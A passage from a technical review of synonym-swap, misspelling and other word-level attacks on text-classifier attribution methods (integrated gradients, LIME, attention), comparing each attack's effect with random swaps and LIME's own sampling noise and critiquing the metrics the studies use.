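The abstract reports a drop of more than 20% in rank correlation when fewer than 10% of the words change. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, however, random swaps alone reduce the correlation from 1 to 0.80, which is 57% of the drop that the attack achieves. When 40–50% of the words change, random swaps account for 77% of the attack's drop. On IMDB with DistilBERT, the attack lowers the correlation by only 0.02 more than random swaps do at the smallest budget. The attack therefore finds more damaging swaps than chance, but random swaps alone produce most of the measured change.

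The second search objective, the centre of mass, has even less effect. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, it gives 0.78 at the smallest budget, against 0.80 for random swaps. When 10% to 20% of words are swapped, random swaps do slightly more damage (0.64, against 0.65 for the centre of mass). On AG News with RoBERTa, however, the centre of mass guides the search better than L2 does, with 0.68 against 0.73 at the smallest budget.

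Top-50% overlap is nearly the same after the attack as after random swaps. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, it is 0.77 after the attack and 0.81 after random swaps at the smallest budget, and 0.60 and 0.62 at the largest. Half the words would overlap by chance, so at the largest budget both leave the top half of the explanation close to a random selection of words.

Sinha and colleagues set negative correlations to zero, which raises the averages most where the attributions change most. The attack's true average at 40–50% of words is therefore probably below 0.31. The control's average would also fall without this step, but probably by less.

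The second is that the buckets contain different sentences. One swap in a five-word sentence changes 20% of the words, so short sentences cannot appear in the first bucket. The steady fall in correlation as the budget grows therefore partly reflects the difference between long and short sentences. This difference has less effect on the comparison between the attack and the control within one bucket.

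The random swaps are not always good synonyms either. The original SST-2 sentences have an average perplexity of 131. For DistilBERT, the average is 353 across all altered versions and 287 across those that the L2 search selected. A random draw should therefore read less naturally than the attack's choice, and some of the control's damage may come from text that no longer reads like English. But the attack's choices also have more than twice the perplexity of the originals. One sentence that passed every filter changed from "a charming and often affecting journey" to "a beautifull and often afflicted rook".

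Sinha and colleagues ran the same attack on LIME. The results for DistilBERT on SST-2 were similar at the smallest budget, with a correlation of 0.64 after the attack and 0.79 after random swaps. On AG News with RoBERTa, however, random swaps sometimes lowered the correlation much more than the attack did. At a budget of 30–40% of words, the correlation was 0.36 after random swaps and 0.51 after the attack. A search that picks the most damaging candidate should do at least as much damage as a random pick from the same pool, unless much of what it measures is noise. LIME's scores vary from run to run, so noise is a likely cause.

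### TextExplanationFooler on six architectures

Ivankay and colleagues tested more classifiers and more data. They trained six architectures: a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (LSTM), an LSTM with one attention layer, and the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They range from about 11,000 parameters for one of the LSTMs to about 125 million for RoBERTa. The five data sets were AG News, IMDB, short film reviews averaging 22 words, Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, and a collection of reliable and unreliable news articles averaging 919 words. The attribution methods were gradient saliency, integrated gradients, and attention weights for models that have them.

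The attack lowered the correlation more than random swaps did on every data set, model and method. The random-swap control randomises both steps of the search but keeps the filters on stop words and word class. Ivankay and colleagues report most of these results as curves, so exact gaps are not available as they are for ExplainFooler. They found no architecture clearly more robust than the others for saliency or integrated gradients, but transformers' attention weights seemed more stable than the other explanations.

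In an ablation that randomized one part of the attack at a time, the choice of synonym mattered much more than the choice of word. With a random word order but the most damaging synonym for each word, the attack was only slightly weaker than the full version. With the proper word order but random synonyms, it was only slightly stronger than the fully random control. The order in which words are swapped matters even less as the budget grows, especially in short texts. A budget of 40% allows eight swaps in a 22-word review, and if half the words are stop words, the attack will reach eight of the eleven others whatever order it uses. The ablation covered only attention in an LSTM on AG News and integrated gradients in an LSTM on film reviews, so it is less certain that the same holds for transformers.

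Ivankay and colleagues attacked each of BERT's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) separately, replacing up to 20% of the words, because attacking all the heads together would average out the effects on individual ones. Attention changed more in the later layers than in the earlier ones, so explanations based on the last layer use some of BERT's less stable attention weights. Heads in the same layer were about equally stable. They leave open why later layers are less stable, but a plausible reason is that the first layer compares tokens that have not yet influenced each other, so a swap affects only the comparisons that involve the new word. By the last layer, every token's representation contains some information from every other token, so one swap can affect all the weights.

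**Transfer.** Ivankay and colleagues also tested swaps built against one classifier and attribution method on a different pair. For example, swaps built against BERT's attention disturbed the integrated gradients of a CNN. When 10% of the words changed, transferred swaps gave average correlations up to about 0.4 lower than random swaps did, but they were much weaker than a direct attack. Because swaps transfer between such different models, their effect probably depends partly on the replacement words themselves, for instance because they are rare, and less on the details of any one network. All three transfer experiments in the main text target a CNN or an LSTM, so they don't show how well swaps transfer to a transformer.

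**Swap lists prepared in advance.** Ivankay and colleagues also built an attack that doesn't query the classifier. They split each test set in half and ran the full attack on the first half, for all their models and methods. For each word, they recorded the most common replacement, then sorted the words by how often the attack had replaced them. To attack a text from the second half, they went down this list and made every swap that applied until the budget ran out.

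In news stories, the most frequent swaps include "said" to "avowed", "new" to "nouvelle" and "oil" to "tar". In film reviews, "good" becomes "decent", "bad" becomes "wicked" and "story" becomes "conte". Many of the replacements are unusual or foreign words that a classifier has seldom seen in such texts, and readers would easily notice some of them.

Applying the lists blindly lowered the correlation more than random swaps did, though all the printed comparisons are for integrated gradients on LSTMs. The attack needs no access to the target model when it is carried out, as Ivankay and colleagues say, but the lists pool earlier attacks on all their models, apparently including the targets. Applying a list also doesn't involve checking whether the predicted class stays the same. If replacing "bad" with "wicked" makes the classifier change a review from negative to positive, the change in attribution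 isn't evidence of fragility. The transfer experiments need the same check on the target model, but their description doesn't mention it.

### Candidates from a language model, and the constant k

TransformerExplanationAttack uses the same word ranking and distance as TextExplanationFooler but gets its candidate replacements from a masked language model, which predicts hidden words in a sentence. With a full-size BERT and one hidden word at a time, the attack took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as TextExplanationFooler. Ivankay and colleagues made the two attacks about equally fast by using a smaller model, DistilBERT, and hiding several words at once. For a 100-word text with a limit of 15 swaps, hiding five words at once takes three queries to the language model instead of 15.

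They judge the result by the robustness constant $k$, which divides the change in the attribution by the change in the text. With $r$ for the Pearson correlation between the two attributions and $c$ for the cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors,

$$k(s)=\max_{\tilde s}\ \frac{d(\tilde s,s)}{d_s(\tilde s,s)},\qquad d=\frac{1-r}{2},\qquad d_s=\frac{1-c}{2}.$$

The maximum is over altered texts $\tilde s$ that are close to the original $s$ and have the same predicted class. The constant for a classifier and an attribution method is the average of $k(s)$ over all texts, and a high value means low robustness.

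When "hit" replaces "press" in "press the delete key", the attribution correlation of −0.05 gives an attribution distance of $(1+0.05)/2=0.525$. The text similarity is 0.98. If that value is already on a scale from 0 to 1, the text distance is 0.02 and $k$, the attribution distance divided by the text distance, is about 26. Ivankay and colleagues report 30. Rounding can explain the difference, because a similarity of 0.9825 rounds to 0.98 and gives $0.525/0.0175=30$. If 0.98 were the raw cosine, $k$ would be about 52, so the first reading fits better.

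The next table keeps the attribution distance at 0.525 and changes only the text similarity.

| Text similarity (0 to 1) | Text distance | $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 10.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 26.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 52.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 525 |

The ratio $k$ of attribution distance to text distance grows without limit as the text distance approaches zero, unless the attribution distance shrinks too. The ratio comes from Lipschitz continuity, a property of functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. For a smooth function of a continuous input, the ratio stays finite because both distances shrink together. A word swap is a jump, with no series of ever smaller edits between "press" and "hit" along which the attribution distance could shrink. A sentence encoder that represents the two as near-synonyms will place them very close together, so the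 ratio becomes huge.

A better encoder, one that gives true synonyms almost the same vector, makes the same classifier and explanation look less robust. A few extreme texts can also distort the average. If 99 texts have a $k$ of 5, adding one with a $k$ of 525 raises the average from 5 to 10.2. A minimum text distance in the denominator would prevent this, but Ivankay and colleagues set only a maximum.

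They also compute a version of $k$ in which the text distance is the relative rise in perplexity. That distance can be zero or negative, because a swap can make a text more predictable. If the perplexity falls from 80 to 76, the formula gives a distance of −0.05 and a $k$ of −10.5, which is meaningless as a measure of robustness. This is more likely with this attack than with its predecessor, because the newer attack draws its candidates from a language model.

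Ivankay and colleagues compared the two attacks on 16 combinations of model and method for each data set, changing up to 40% of the words and averaging over three random seeds. The area under the curve of $k$ against the share of words changed was 30% to 50% larger for the new attack in most cases when a sentence encoder measured the text distance, and 50% to 150% larger with perplexity. The new attack also produced lower attribution correlations, so the gain didn't come only from smaller text distances. At each step, the published algorithm keeps the swap that changes the attribution most, and it calculates $k$ afterwards. Searching directly for the highest $k$ would probably find higher values, mostly by choosing swaps that the encoder scores as very small changes.

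How much to trust the high values of $k$ depends on the encoder. In one of their headlines, "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" becomes "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers". The correlation falls to 0.02, with a text similarity of 0.97 and a $k$ of 14.9. But "steelers" isn't a synonym of "streak", and the new headline sets Pittsburgh's quarterback against his own team, so a reader would expect the explanation to change. The encoder treats the two headlines as nearly identical, so $k$ indicates severe fragility. Fluent candidates like this one are harder to spot than "newspaper the delete key", but they can change the meaning just as much.

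### Five attribution methods under the same attack

Yang and colleagues compared the stability of LIME, integrated gradients and three simpler attribution methods. Leave-one-out scores each word by how much the class probability drops when that word is removed. Vanilla gradient multiplies the gradient at a word by the word's embedding, and smooth gradient averages this over copies of the input with random noise added. They tested the methods on two classifiers, BERT and a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions), using 500 correctly classified texts from SST-2 and from IMDB.

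The attack takes its candidate replacements from OpenHowNet, a dictionary that breaks each word into sememes, the smallest units of meaning. "Writer" has the sememes *human*, *compile* and *literature*, which it shares with words such as "poet" and "author". The attack changes exactly one, two or three words. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Method | BERT, SST-2, 1 swap | Same, words in random order | BERT, SST-2, 3 swaps | BERT, IMDB, 1 swap | BiLSTM, SST-2, 1 swap |
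|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Smooth gradient | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order in every column. Integrated gradients, a gradient method, ranks above leave-one-out, a perturbation method, which doesn't quite fit Yang and colleagues' conclusion that methods that perturb the input are more stable than those that use gradients. The differences between methods also depend heavily on the classifier. After one swap on SST-2, the gap between the best and worst methods is 0.32 for BERT and 0.06 for the BiLSTM.

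The result for integrated gradients agrees with ExplainFooler's. One swap in a text of at least ten words changes at most 10% of the text, and the correlation of 0.71 for BERT is close to the 0.65 for DistilBERT, although the two studies took their candidate synonyms from different sources. The results for LIME differ. Yang and colleagues found it clearly the most stable method, but Sinha and colleagues found it about as fragile as integrated gradients. The number of samples that LIME draws may explain this, since more samples mean less noise. Sinha and colleagues used 500, but Yang and colleagues don't give a number.

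Yang and colleagues also report that a single swap changed the ranks of between 80% and 93% of words for BERT on SST-2. These figures overstate how much the ranking changed. If one word falls from first to last place in a 20-word sentence, the 19 others each move up one place, so every rank changes, but the Spearman correlation is still 0.71.

In the random-order test, the attack picks words at random but still chooses the most damaging replacement for each. This does less damage, especially with one swap, where the correlation for integrated gradients rises from 0.71 to 0.80. The order in which words are attacked made little difference in TextExplanationFooler, which used a larger swap budget. With one swap, the order decides which word the attack changes, while with many swaps the attack eventually reaches most of them. Yang and colleagues also find that order matters less with more swaps,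 as the gap for integrated gradients narrows to 0.06 with two. They did not test random replacements, so we can't tell from their results how much a search adds over ordinary synonyms.

After one swap, using WordNet, a synonym database, instead of the sememe dictionary raised the correlations for the BiLSTM on IMDB by 0.01 to 0.03. Using more steps to approximate the integral in integrated gradients lowered the share of words that changed rank by little more than one percentage point, so numerical error seems to explain little of the method's fragility.

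The most useful addition by Yang and colleagues is a human check, which Sinha and colleagues did not make. Four postgraduates rated how similar each altered text was in meaning to the original, as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). For BERT on SST-2, the average rating was about 2.74 after one swap, between 2.42 and 2.48 after two, and between 2.12 and 2.23 after three. Yang and colleagues present the ratings as evidence that the meaning stays unchanged. This is reasonable for one swap, but after three the average is much closer to "medium" than to "high". Attacks that change 40% or 50% of the words alter the text far more. The results for one or two swaps are therefore the safest to use, and they show moderate reshuffling, with a correlation of about 0.7 for integrated gradients on BERT.

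### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

No study seems to have repeated these attacks on current models. Recent work on text attributions is mostly about how to measure changes in them. Burger (2025) argues in *Quantifying True Robustness* for giving synonyms partial credit when comparing explanations, the correction that Burger and colleagues applied to LIME. This correction matters less for the four attacks above because they compare scores position by position.

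Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*. They gave each word a 20% chance of being replaced with a random WordNet synonym and computed SHAP values for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on SST-2 and IMDB. Their stability score for BERT on SST-2 test sentences fell from 0.110 to 0.095, a statistically significant drop ($p=0.021$).

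This score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of different texts from the same class, computed first for the originals and then for the paraphrases, so it never compares a text with its own paraphrase. Cosine similarity compares two lists position by position, so the score depends on whether, for example, the third word of one review happens to matter as much as the third word of another. Low values are therefore expected, and a small fall is a poor indicator of whether any single explanation changed. Sakib and colleagues call DistilBERT's explanations more robust to paraphrasing, but its score on the same sentences started close to zero and fell from 0.0061 to 0.0053. That is a 13% fall, almost the same as BERT's 14%.

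Other recent studies test text-generating language models instead of classifiers, and they change the input in different ways. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds random noise to the token embeddings of Microsoft's Phi-3 medium and measures how much each token's attribution score varies. Scores from its new method varied less than those from older methods. But a slightly shifted embedding usually does not match any word, so this test is closer to the pixel noise of image studies than to a synonym swap. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses reworded prompts, which change many words at once, and does not search for the most damaging version. The greedy attacks have not been tested on models much larger than RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters.

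## Does LIME change because of the attack or because of its own sampling noise?

In ExplainFooler's experiments on LIME, random swaps sometimes changed the explanations more than the attack did, which suggests that LIME's own randomness causes part of the measured change. The change under attack is evidence of an effect from the attacker's edits only if it is larger than the change from running LIME twice on the original sentence.

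### How LIME explains a text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME for any kind of classifier. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard program does with a text of $d$ distinct words:

1. It picks a number $s$ from 1 to $d$, each equally likely, then picks $s$ words at random and deletes every occurrence of them.
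2. It sends the shortened copy to the classifier and records the probability $y$ of the class it is explaining.
3. It weights the copy by how close it is to the original, $\pi=\exp\big(-(1-\sqrt{1-s/d})^2/2\nu^2\big)$, where $\nu$ is a setting called the bandwidth, 0.25 by default.
4. After $n$ copies (5,000 by default), it fits a linear model to the results.

With $z_{ij}=1$ if copy $i$ still contains word $j$ and 0 otherwise, the fit minimises

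$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2 ,$$

where the last term is a small penalty on large coefficients. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the score of word $j$.

LIME gives a copy of the sentence a weight of 0.98 if it has lost a tenth of its words, 0.50 if it has lost half, and 0.02 if it has lost nine tenths. LIME is equally likely to delete any number of words, so the average copy has lost about half of them, and the explanation is fitted largely to fragments of the sentence.

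### Why two runs disagree

A sentence with 20 distinct words has 1,048,575 possible shortened copies, and 5,000 draws cover less than 0.5% of them. Even large samples can give different coefficients because the probability is not a sum of separate contributions from each word. For example, "not" changes what "bad" contributes, and probabilities level off near 1. The linear model cannot fit such effects exactly, and its errors depend on which copies are drawn, so each score scatters around the value it would reach with unlimited copies. The scatter shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

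Sampling noise changes the ranking mainly where scores are close together, as they often are below the top word. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) gives LIME's scores for a patient's description of headaches. The top six are "headaches" (2.80), "sensitivity" (0.30), "having" (0.26), "tried" (0.25), "sound" (0.25) and "vomiting" (0.21). Suppose the scores would converge to these values with enough copies, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02 at 5,000 copies and therefore 0.063 at 500. The table gives the chance that a single run puts two of the words in the wrong order.

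| Pair of words | Gap between scores | 5,000 copies | 500 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "headaches" and "sensitivity" | 2.50 | 0% | 0% |
| "sensitivity" and "tried" | 0.05 | 4% | 29% |
| "having" and "tried" | 0.01 | 36% | 46% |

Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the copies by closeness to the original. Weighting limits the influence of near-empty fragments, but it also reduces the effective sample size. By the usual formula, 5,000 copies with the default weights carry about as much information as 3,300 equally weighted ones. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes the claim more directly and identifies sampling as a source of statistical uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

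Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores settle around fixed values as $n$ grows, but their guarantee is of little practical use for choosing $n$. The number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and, at the default bandwidth, contains a factor of $e^{160}$, about $10^{69}$. The scores also depend on the settings, however many copies are used. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the score of the word "came" is negative at a bandwidth of 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

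### Measuring the noise first

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this instability before running any attacks. They trained DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on each of three data sets: IMDB film reviews (230 tokens on average), descriptions of symptoms labelled with one of 21 diagnoses (29 tokens), and short tweets labelled for gender bias (11 tokens). They explained unaltered texts with between 1,000 and 7,000 copies and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000.

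| Data set | Mean similarity | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 82.0% | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Symptoms | 84.0% | 84.4% | 72.9% |
| IMDB | 71.5% | 70.4% | 67.3% |

An explanation of an unchanged film review can lose more than a quarter of its similarity just because the number of copies changed. These averages include the noisy runs with 1,000 copies, so they probably overstate the difference between two runs at 5,000. The explanations became more consistent as the number of copies rose, with diminishing returns, and for IMDB they were still unsteady below 4,000. Burger, Chen and Le conclude that testing ExplainFooler with 500 copies greatly overstated LIME's sensitivity to word swaps.

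### XAIFooler

The attack, XAIFooler, is another greedy search over synonyms. Unlike the earlier text attacks, it leaves unchanged the $k$ words that matter most to the original explanation ($k$ is 5 for IMDB, 3 for symptoms and 2 for tweets). It also skips stop words, and it ranks the remaining words by how much the prediction changes when each one is removed. It then chooses replacements much as TextExplanationFooler does.

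The paper gives the attack's budget as 10% of the words, with a minimum of three, in the main text and as 20% in the appendix. The three-word minimum would change 27% of an 11-word tweet. To limit LIME's sampling noise, Burger, Chen and Le used 4,500 perturbed copies for IMDB, 2,500 for symptoms and 1,500 for tweets. Attacking a single text on RoBERTa still took seven to nine minutes, most of it spent running LIME.

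**Rank-biased overlap.** XAIFooler measures the distance between explanations with rank-biased overlap (RBO). Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which may share only some items and whose top places matter most. Let $A_i$ be the share of items that two lists have in common among their first $i$. For lists of length $m$,

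$$\mathrm{RBO}=A_m\,p^m+(1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{m}p^{\,i-1}A_i ,$$

where $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls off down the list. A low $p$ puts nearly all the weight at the top.

If two lists differ only in the order of their first two items, they share nothing at depth 1, so $A_1=0$, and agree completely at every later depth, so $A_i=1$. The sum from depth 2 onwards is $(1-p)(p+p^2+\dots+p^{m-1})=p-p^m$, and adding the formula's first term, $p^m$, gives a score of $p$. Two lists with different first items cannot score higher than this.

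Burger, Chen and Le chose $p$ to suit the length of the texts, so the same swap counts very differently across their data sets.

| Neighbours that trade places | Tweets ($p=0.32$) | Symptoms ($p=0.49$) | IMDB ($p=0.75$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 3rd and 4th | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The search therefore gains most by moving the top-ranked word out of first place. If the top two words are nearly tied, sampling noise alone can do that.

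### How far the attack exceeds the noise

Burger, Chen and Le compared XAIFooler with a rerun of LIME on the unchanged text, random swaps, and the same search using other distances. The next table averages their results over the three classifiers. "Rank change" is how far the top $k$ words moved, and "top words kept" is the share of those words still in the top $k$.

| Data set and measure | Rerun, text unchanged | Random swaps | Search by L2 distance | XAIFooler |
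|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, rank change | 5.5 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| IMDB, top 5 words kept | 83% | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| Symptoms, rank change | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Symptoms, top 3 words kept | 83% | 81% | 74% | 71% |
| Tweets, rank change | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Tweets, top 2 words kept | 90% | 75% | 71% | 73% |

The attack changes LIME's word ranking twice as much as sampling noise does on IMDB and almost four times as much on tweets. It has a much smaller effect on which words reach the top. Rerunning LIME on an unchanged film review displaces 0.9 of the top five words on average, and XAIFooler displaces 1.35, about half a word more. Over all nine pairs of data set and classifier, reruns alone cause 54% as much loss of top words as XAIFooler, and random swaps cause 77% as much. RBO also had little advantage over L2 distance on tweets, where the L2 search displaced slightly more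 of the top words.

Even this comparison probably understates the noise. The baseline is an ordinary rerun, while the search looks at many explanations per text and keeps the one that differs most from the original. Suppose similarity between runs averages 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the attacker tries 50 swaps that have no real effect. The lowest of the 50 similarities would average 0.72, and the attack would seem to work. The published algorithm returns the explanation it found during the search and doesn't draw a new one for the final text. A fairer control would rerun LIME on the original text as many times as the search runs it and keep the most different result.

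XAIFooler's ablation study doesn't settle this either. The average rank change was 3.5 with random words and random replacements, 4.6 when the program searched for the replacements, and 6.1 when it also ordered the words to replace. The two versions that search pick the most extreme explanation, so LIME's sampling noise also increases their rank change.

Some swaps exploit how LIME handles repeated words. In a tweet that contains both "think" and "thinking", XAIFooler changed "think" to "thinking", and "thinking" rose from fifth to first in LIME's ranking. LIME deletes all copies of a word together, so after the swap a single score covers two positions. The classifier still receives two separate tokens, and an attribution method that scores each position would not merge them.

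### When a synonym counts as a lost word

RBO and most other list measures match words by spelling, so they can exaggerate the success of attacks on LIME, as Burger argues. His correction to the Jaccard index gives synonyms partial credit:

$$J_W(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}\mathrm{Syn}\big(a,M(a)\big)}{|A\cup B|} .$$

Here $M(a)$ is the word in the new text that corresponds to $a$, and Syn is 1 for identical words and lower for less similar ones.

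In Burger's example, "really sick" and "worried" become "real sickly" and "alarmed". The two seven-word explanations share four of their ten distinct words, so their plain Jaccard index is 0.40. The weighted index is 0.64, which implies an average credit of 0.8 for each of the three replaced words. Perfect synonyms would raise it only to 0.70, because the denominator counts both words in each pair. Burger also describes a version that counts each pair once, which would give 0.91 here.

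He applied the correction to completed attacks on DistilBERT, using word vectors and, as a check, WordNet, where a replacement gets credit only if it is a listed synonym. The table shows the attack's success rate averaged over four similarity thresholds from 30% to 60%.

| Measure | Tweets: plain | Word vectors | WordNet | Symptoms: plain | Word vectors | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 54% | 1% | 34% | 64% | 8% | 28% |
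| Spearman's footrule | 59% | 3% | 0% | 67% | 2% | 1% |
| RBO, $p=0.5$ | 30% | 27% | 29% | 18% | 17% | 17% |
| RBO, $p=0.9$ | 9% | 0% | 5% | 9% | 3% | 8% |

Burger concludes that the source of the synonyms matters little, which is true of RBO with $p=0.5$ but not of the Jaccard index on tweets, where the result is 1% or 34% depending on the source. WordNet doesn't list many of the attacker's replacements as synonyms, but that doesn't show whether they keep the meaning. The near-zero rates for the footrule are partly due to its formula, which divides the distance a word has moved by the replacement's similarity to the original. A replacement that stays at the same rank therefore adds nothing, however poor a synonym it is.

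RBO with a low $p$ hardly changes, probably because the attack protects the top words and its replacements sit further down, where RBO gives them little weight. XAIFooler's results are therefore more vulnerable to the problem of noise than to Burger's objection. One of Burger's weighted RBO values looks wrong. In the "sickly" example, "rash" and "body" swap first and second place, so RBO with $p=0.5$ cannot exceed 0.5, yet the paper gives 0.88. Either the program gave "rash" and "body" credit for being similar, or the figure is a mistake.

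Burger corrected only the final scores and left the search as it was, because a rerun would have taken over a month of computing. He says this understates his conclusions, since the correction can only raise similarity. But an attacker guided by the weighted measure would choose different swaps and probably succeed more often than the corrected rates suggest.

### Thresholds and better searches

Burger, Walter and Le set their loosest threshold for a successful attack at 60% similarity, because LIME's sampling noise alone can lower similarity to nearly 70%. Stricter thresholds leave more room for noise, but meeting them takes more word swaps, which damage the text. In a patient's description of headaches, one swap ("pain" to "agony") lowers similarity to 60%, two to 50%, four to 40% and seven to 30%. After seven swaps, the text includes "I ai strived taking over-the-counter agony relievers".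 "Headaches" remains the top word throughout, with a score about ten times that of the next word, so a doctor would learn much the same thing even from the explanation with 30% similarity.

Greedy search may use more swaps than necessary. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, tried a genetic algorithm with a population of ten altered texts and at most ten generations. On symptom descriptions, with RBO at $p=0.5$ and a 50% threshold, it succeeded on 50% of texts, compared with 22% for greedy search. On tweets the rates were 47% and 45%, and under some measures greedy search did better. Each rate is based on about twenty texts, so differences of five or ten points mean little.

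The genetic algorithm also sometimes found a better swap. To disturb the explanation for a text about a rash, greedy search changed "knees" to "hips", while the genetic algorithm changed "covered" to "encompassed". But the genetic algorithm took about 3.5 times as long per text. If it spent most of that time on extra runs of LIME, it had more chances to draw an unusual explanation, so some of its advantage may again be noise.

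## What do misspellings and rewordings do to attributions?

The attacks described so far replace one word with another, so each word in the original sentence has a counterpart in the new one. Misspellings and rewordings can change the units that receive attribution scores. Researchers then have to choose how to match the old scores with the new ones, and that choice can change the result.

### How one typo changes the list of scores

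A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text, usually keeps common words whole and breaks rarer ones into fragments. In an example from *More Than Words* (2021), "ailments" becomes "ai", "##lm" and "##ents", where the hash signs mark a fragment that continues a word. A typo can split a common word in the same way. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is a single token, but the misspelling "asssembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly". The model has rarely seen "sembly" in training, so it has to work out the word from the context.

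Suppose a classifier labels the headline "assembly passes budget bill" as politics, and the four words have attribution scores of 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.15. A typo in "assembly" then splits it into two fragments, so there are five scores. The third now belongs to "passes" instead of "budget", so a comparison by position would pair the wrong words. Merging the fragments back into one word restores the pairs, but there are several ways to merge them.

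Sinha and colleagues had this problem with ExplainFooler, because many of their replacement words also split into fragments. They considered giving each word the average of its fragments' scores, but chose the score with the largest absolute value, keeping its sign, because scores with opposite signs can cancel out in an average. Other studies add the fragments' scores. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) does this for SHAP values so that the word scores still add up to the same total.

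The table applies the three rules to the headline in two invented cases. In one, the fragments of "asssembly" have opposite signs, and in the other they share the original score of 0.60. The other three words keep their scores. The Spearman correlation compares the new word scores with the original ones.

| Merging rule | Fragments −0.30 and 0.50: merged score | Spearman | Fragments 0.32 and 0.28: merged score | Spearman |
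|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

The same typo can therefore leave the ranking unchanged or disturb it considerably, depending on the merging rule. The sum is the natural choice for integrated gradients and SHAP because their scores are shares of a total. In the first case, the word's contribution really fell from 0.60 to 0.20, and the largest-value rule hides most of the fall. In the second case, the contribution didn't change, but the other two rules make it appear to have halved. Sums suit gradient saliency less well, since its scores are all positive and a word could gain importance just by splitting into more fragments.

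There is still no standard rule for merging the scores of a word's fragments. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the plain maximum for BERT, which differs from ExplainFooler's rule when the score with the largest absolute value is negative. For fragments of −0.50 and 0.30, the plain maximum is 0.30 and ExplainFooler's rule gives −0.50. Generative models have the same problem. *DePass* (2025), which introduces an attribution method for them, notes that scores can spread over a word's fragments and suggests that a high score on one fragment may show which part triggered the model's memory of the whole word. Merging the scores would discard that information. LIME avoids the problem because it deletes and scores whole words, although the classifier still receives the fragments.

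### Misspellings compared with other edits

Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) ran the main experiment on misspellings in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*. They tested integrated gradients on a RoBERTa classifier with the 872 validation sentences of SST-2, the set of film-review sentences that ExplainFooler also used. They report in the abstract that small changes can largely disturb the explanation for "up to 86%" of the tested samples. That figure is the success rate of misspellings alone, the most effective of four kinds of edit.

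Their attack changes words one at a time, up to about 30% of the sentence. It succeeds if the predicted class stays the same and the cosine similarity between the old and new attribution scores falls below a threshold. Misspellings come from a collection of common errors in more than 6,000 words. For words not in the collection, the attack replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, so "astounding" becomes "astoumding". Inflection changes only the form of a word, such as its tense or number. Synonyms come from the same corrected word vectors that other attacks use.

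| Kind of edit | Words changed, on average | Predicted class changed | Meaning changed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 4.3% | 8.5% | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 9.0% | 5.6% | 67.1% |
| Inflection | 2.0 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 32.1% |

The threshold may not be the same in every row, as Atmakuri and colleagues mention a similarity of 0.6 for misspellings and 0.5 for deletion. This difference doesn't explain the gap between misspellings and deletion. Misspellings pushed the similarity below 0.5 for 705 sentences whose meaning stayed close to the original. Even if these include every sentence whose predicted class changed, more than three quarters of the 872 would still count as successes at a threshold of 0.5.

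Which words the attack edits matters more. It misspells the word with the highest score but deletes the words with the lowest scores. Deleting a single word succeeded for only 7% of sentences, and the rate reached 32% only when a greedy search could delete several. The table therefore compares damaging the most important word with removing unimportant ones, so it doesn't show that misspelling a word does more harm than deleting it. Testing that would require misspelling and deleting the same words.

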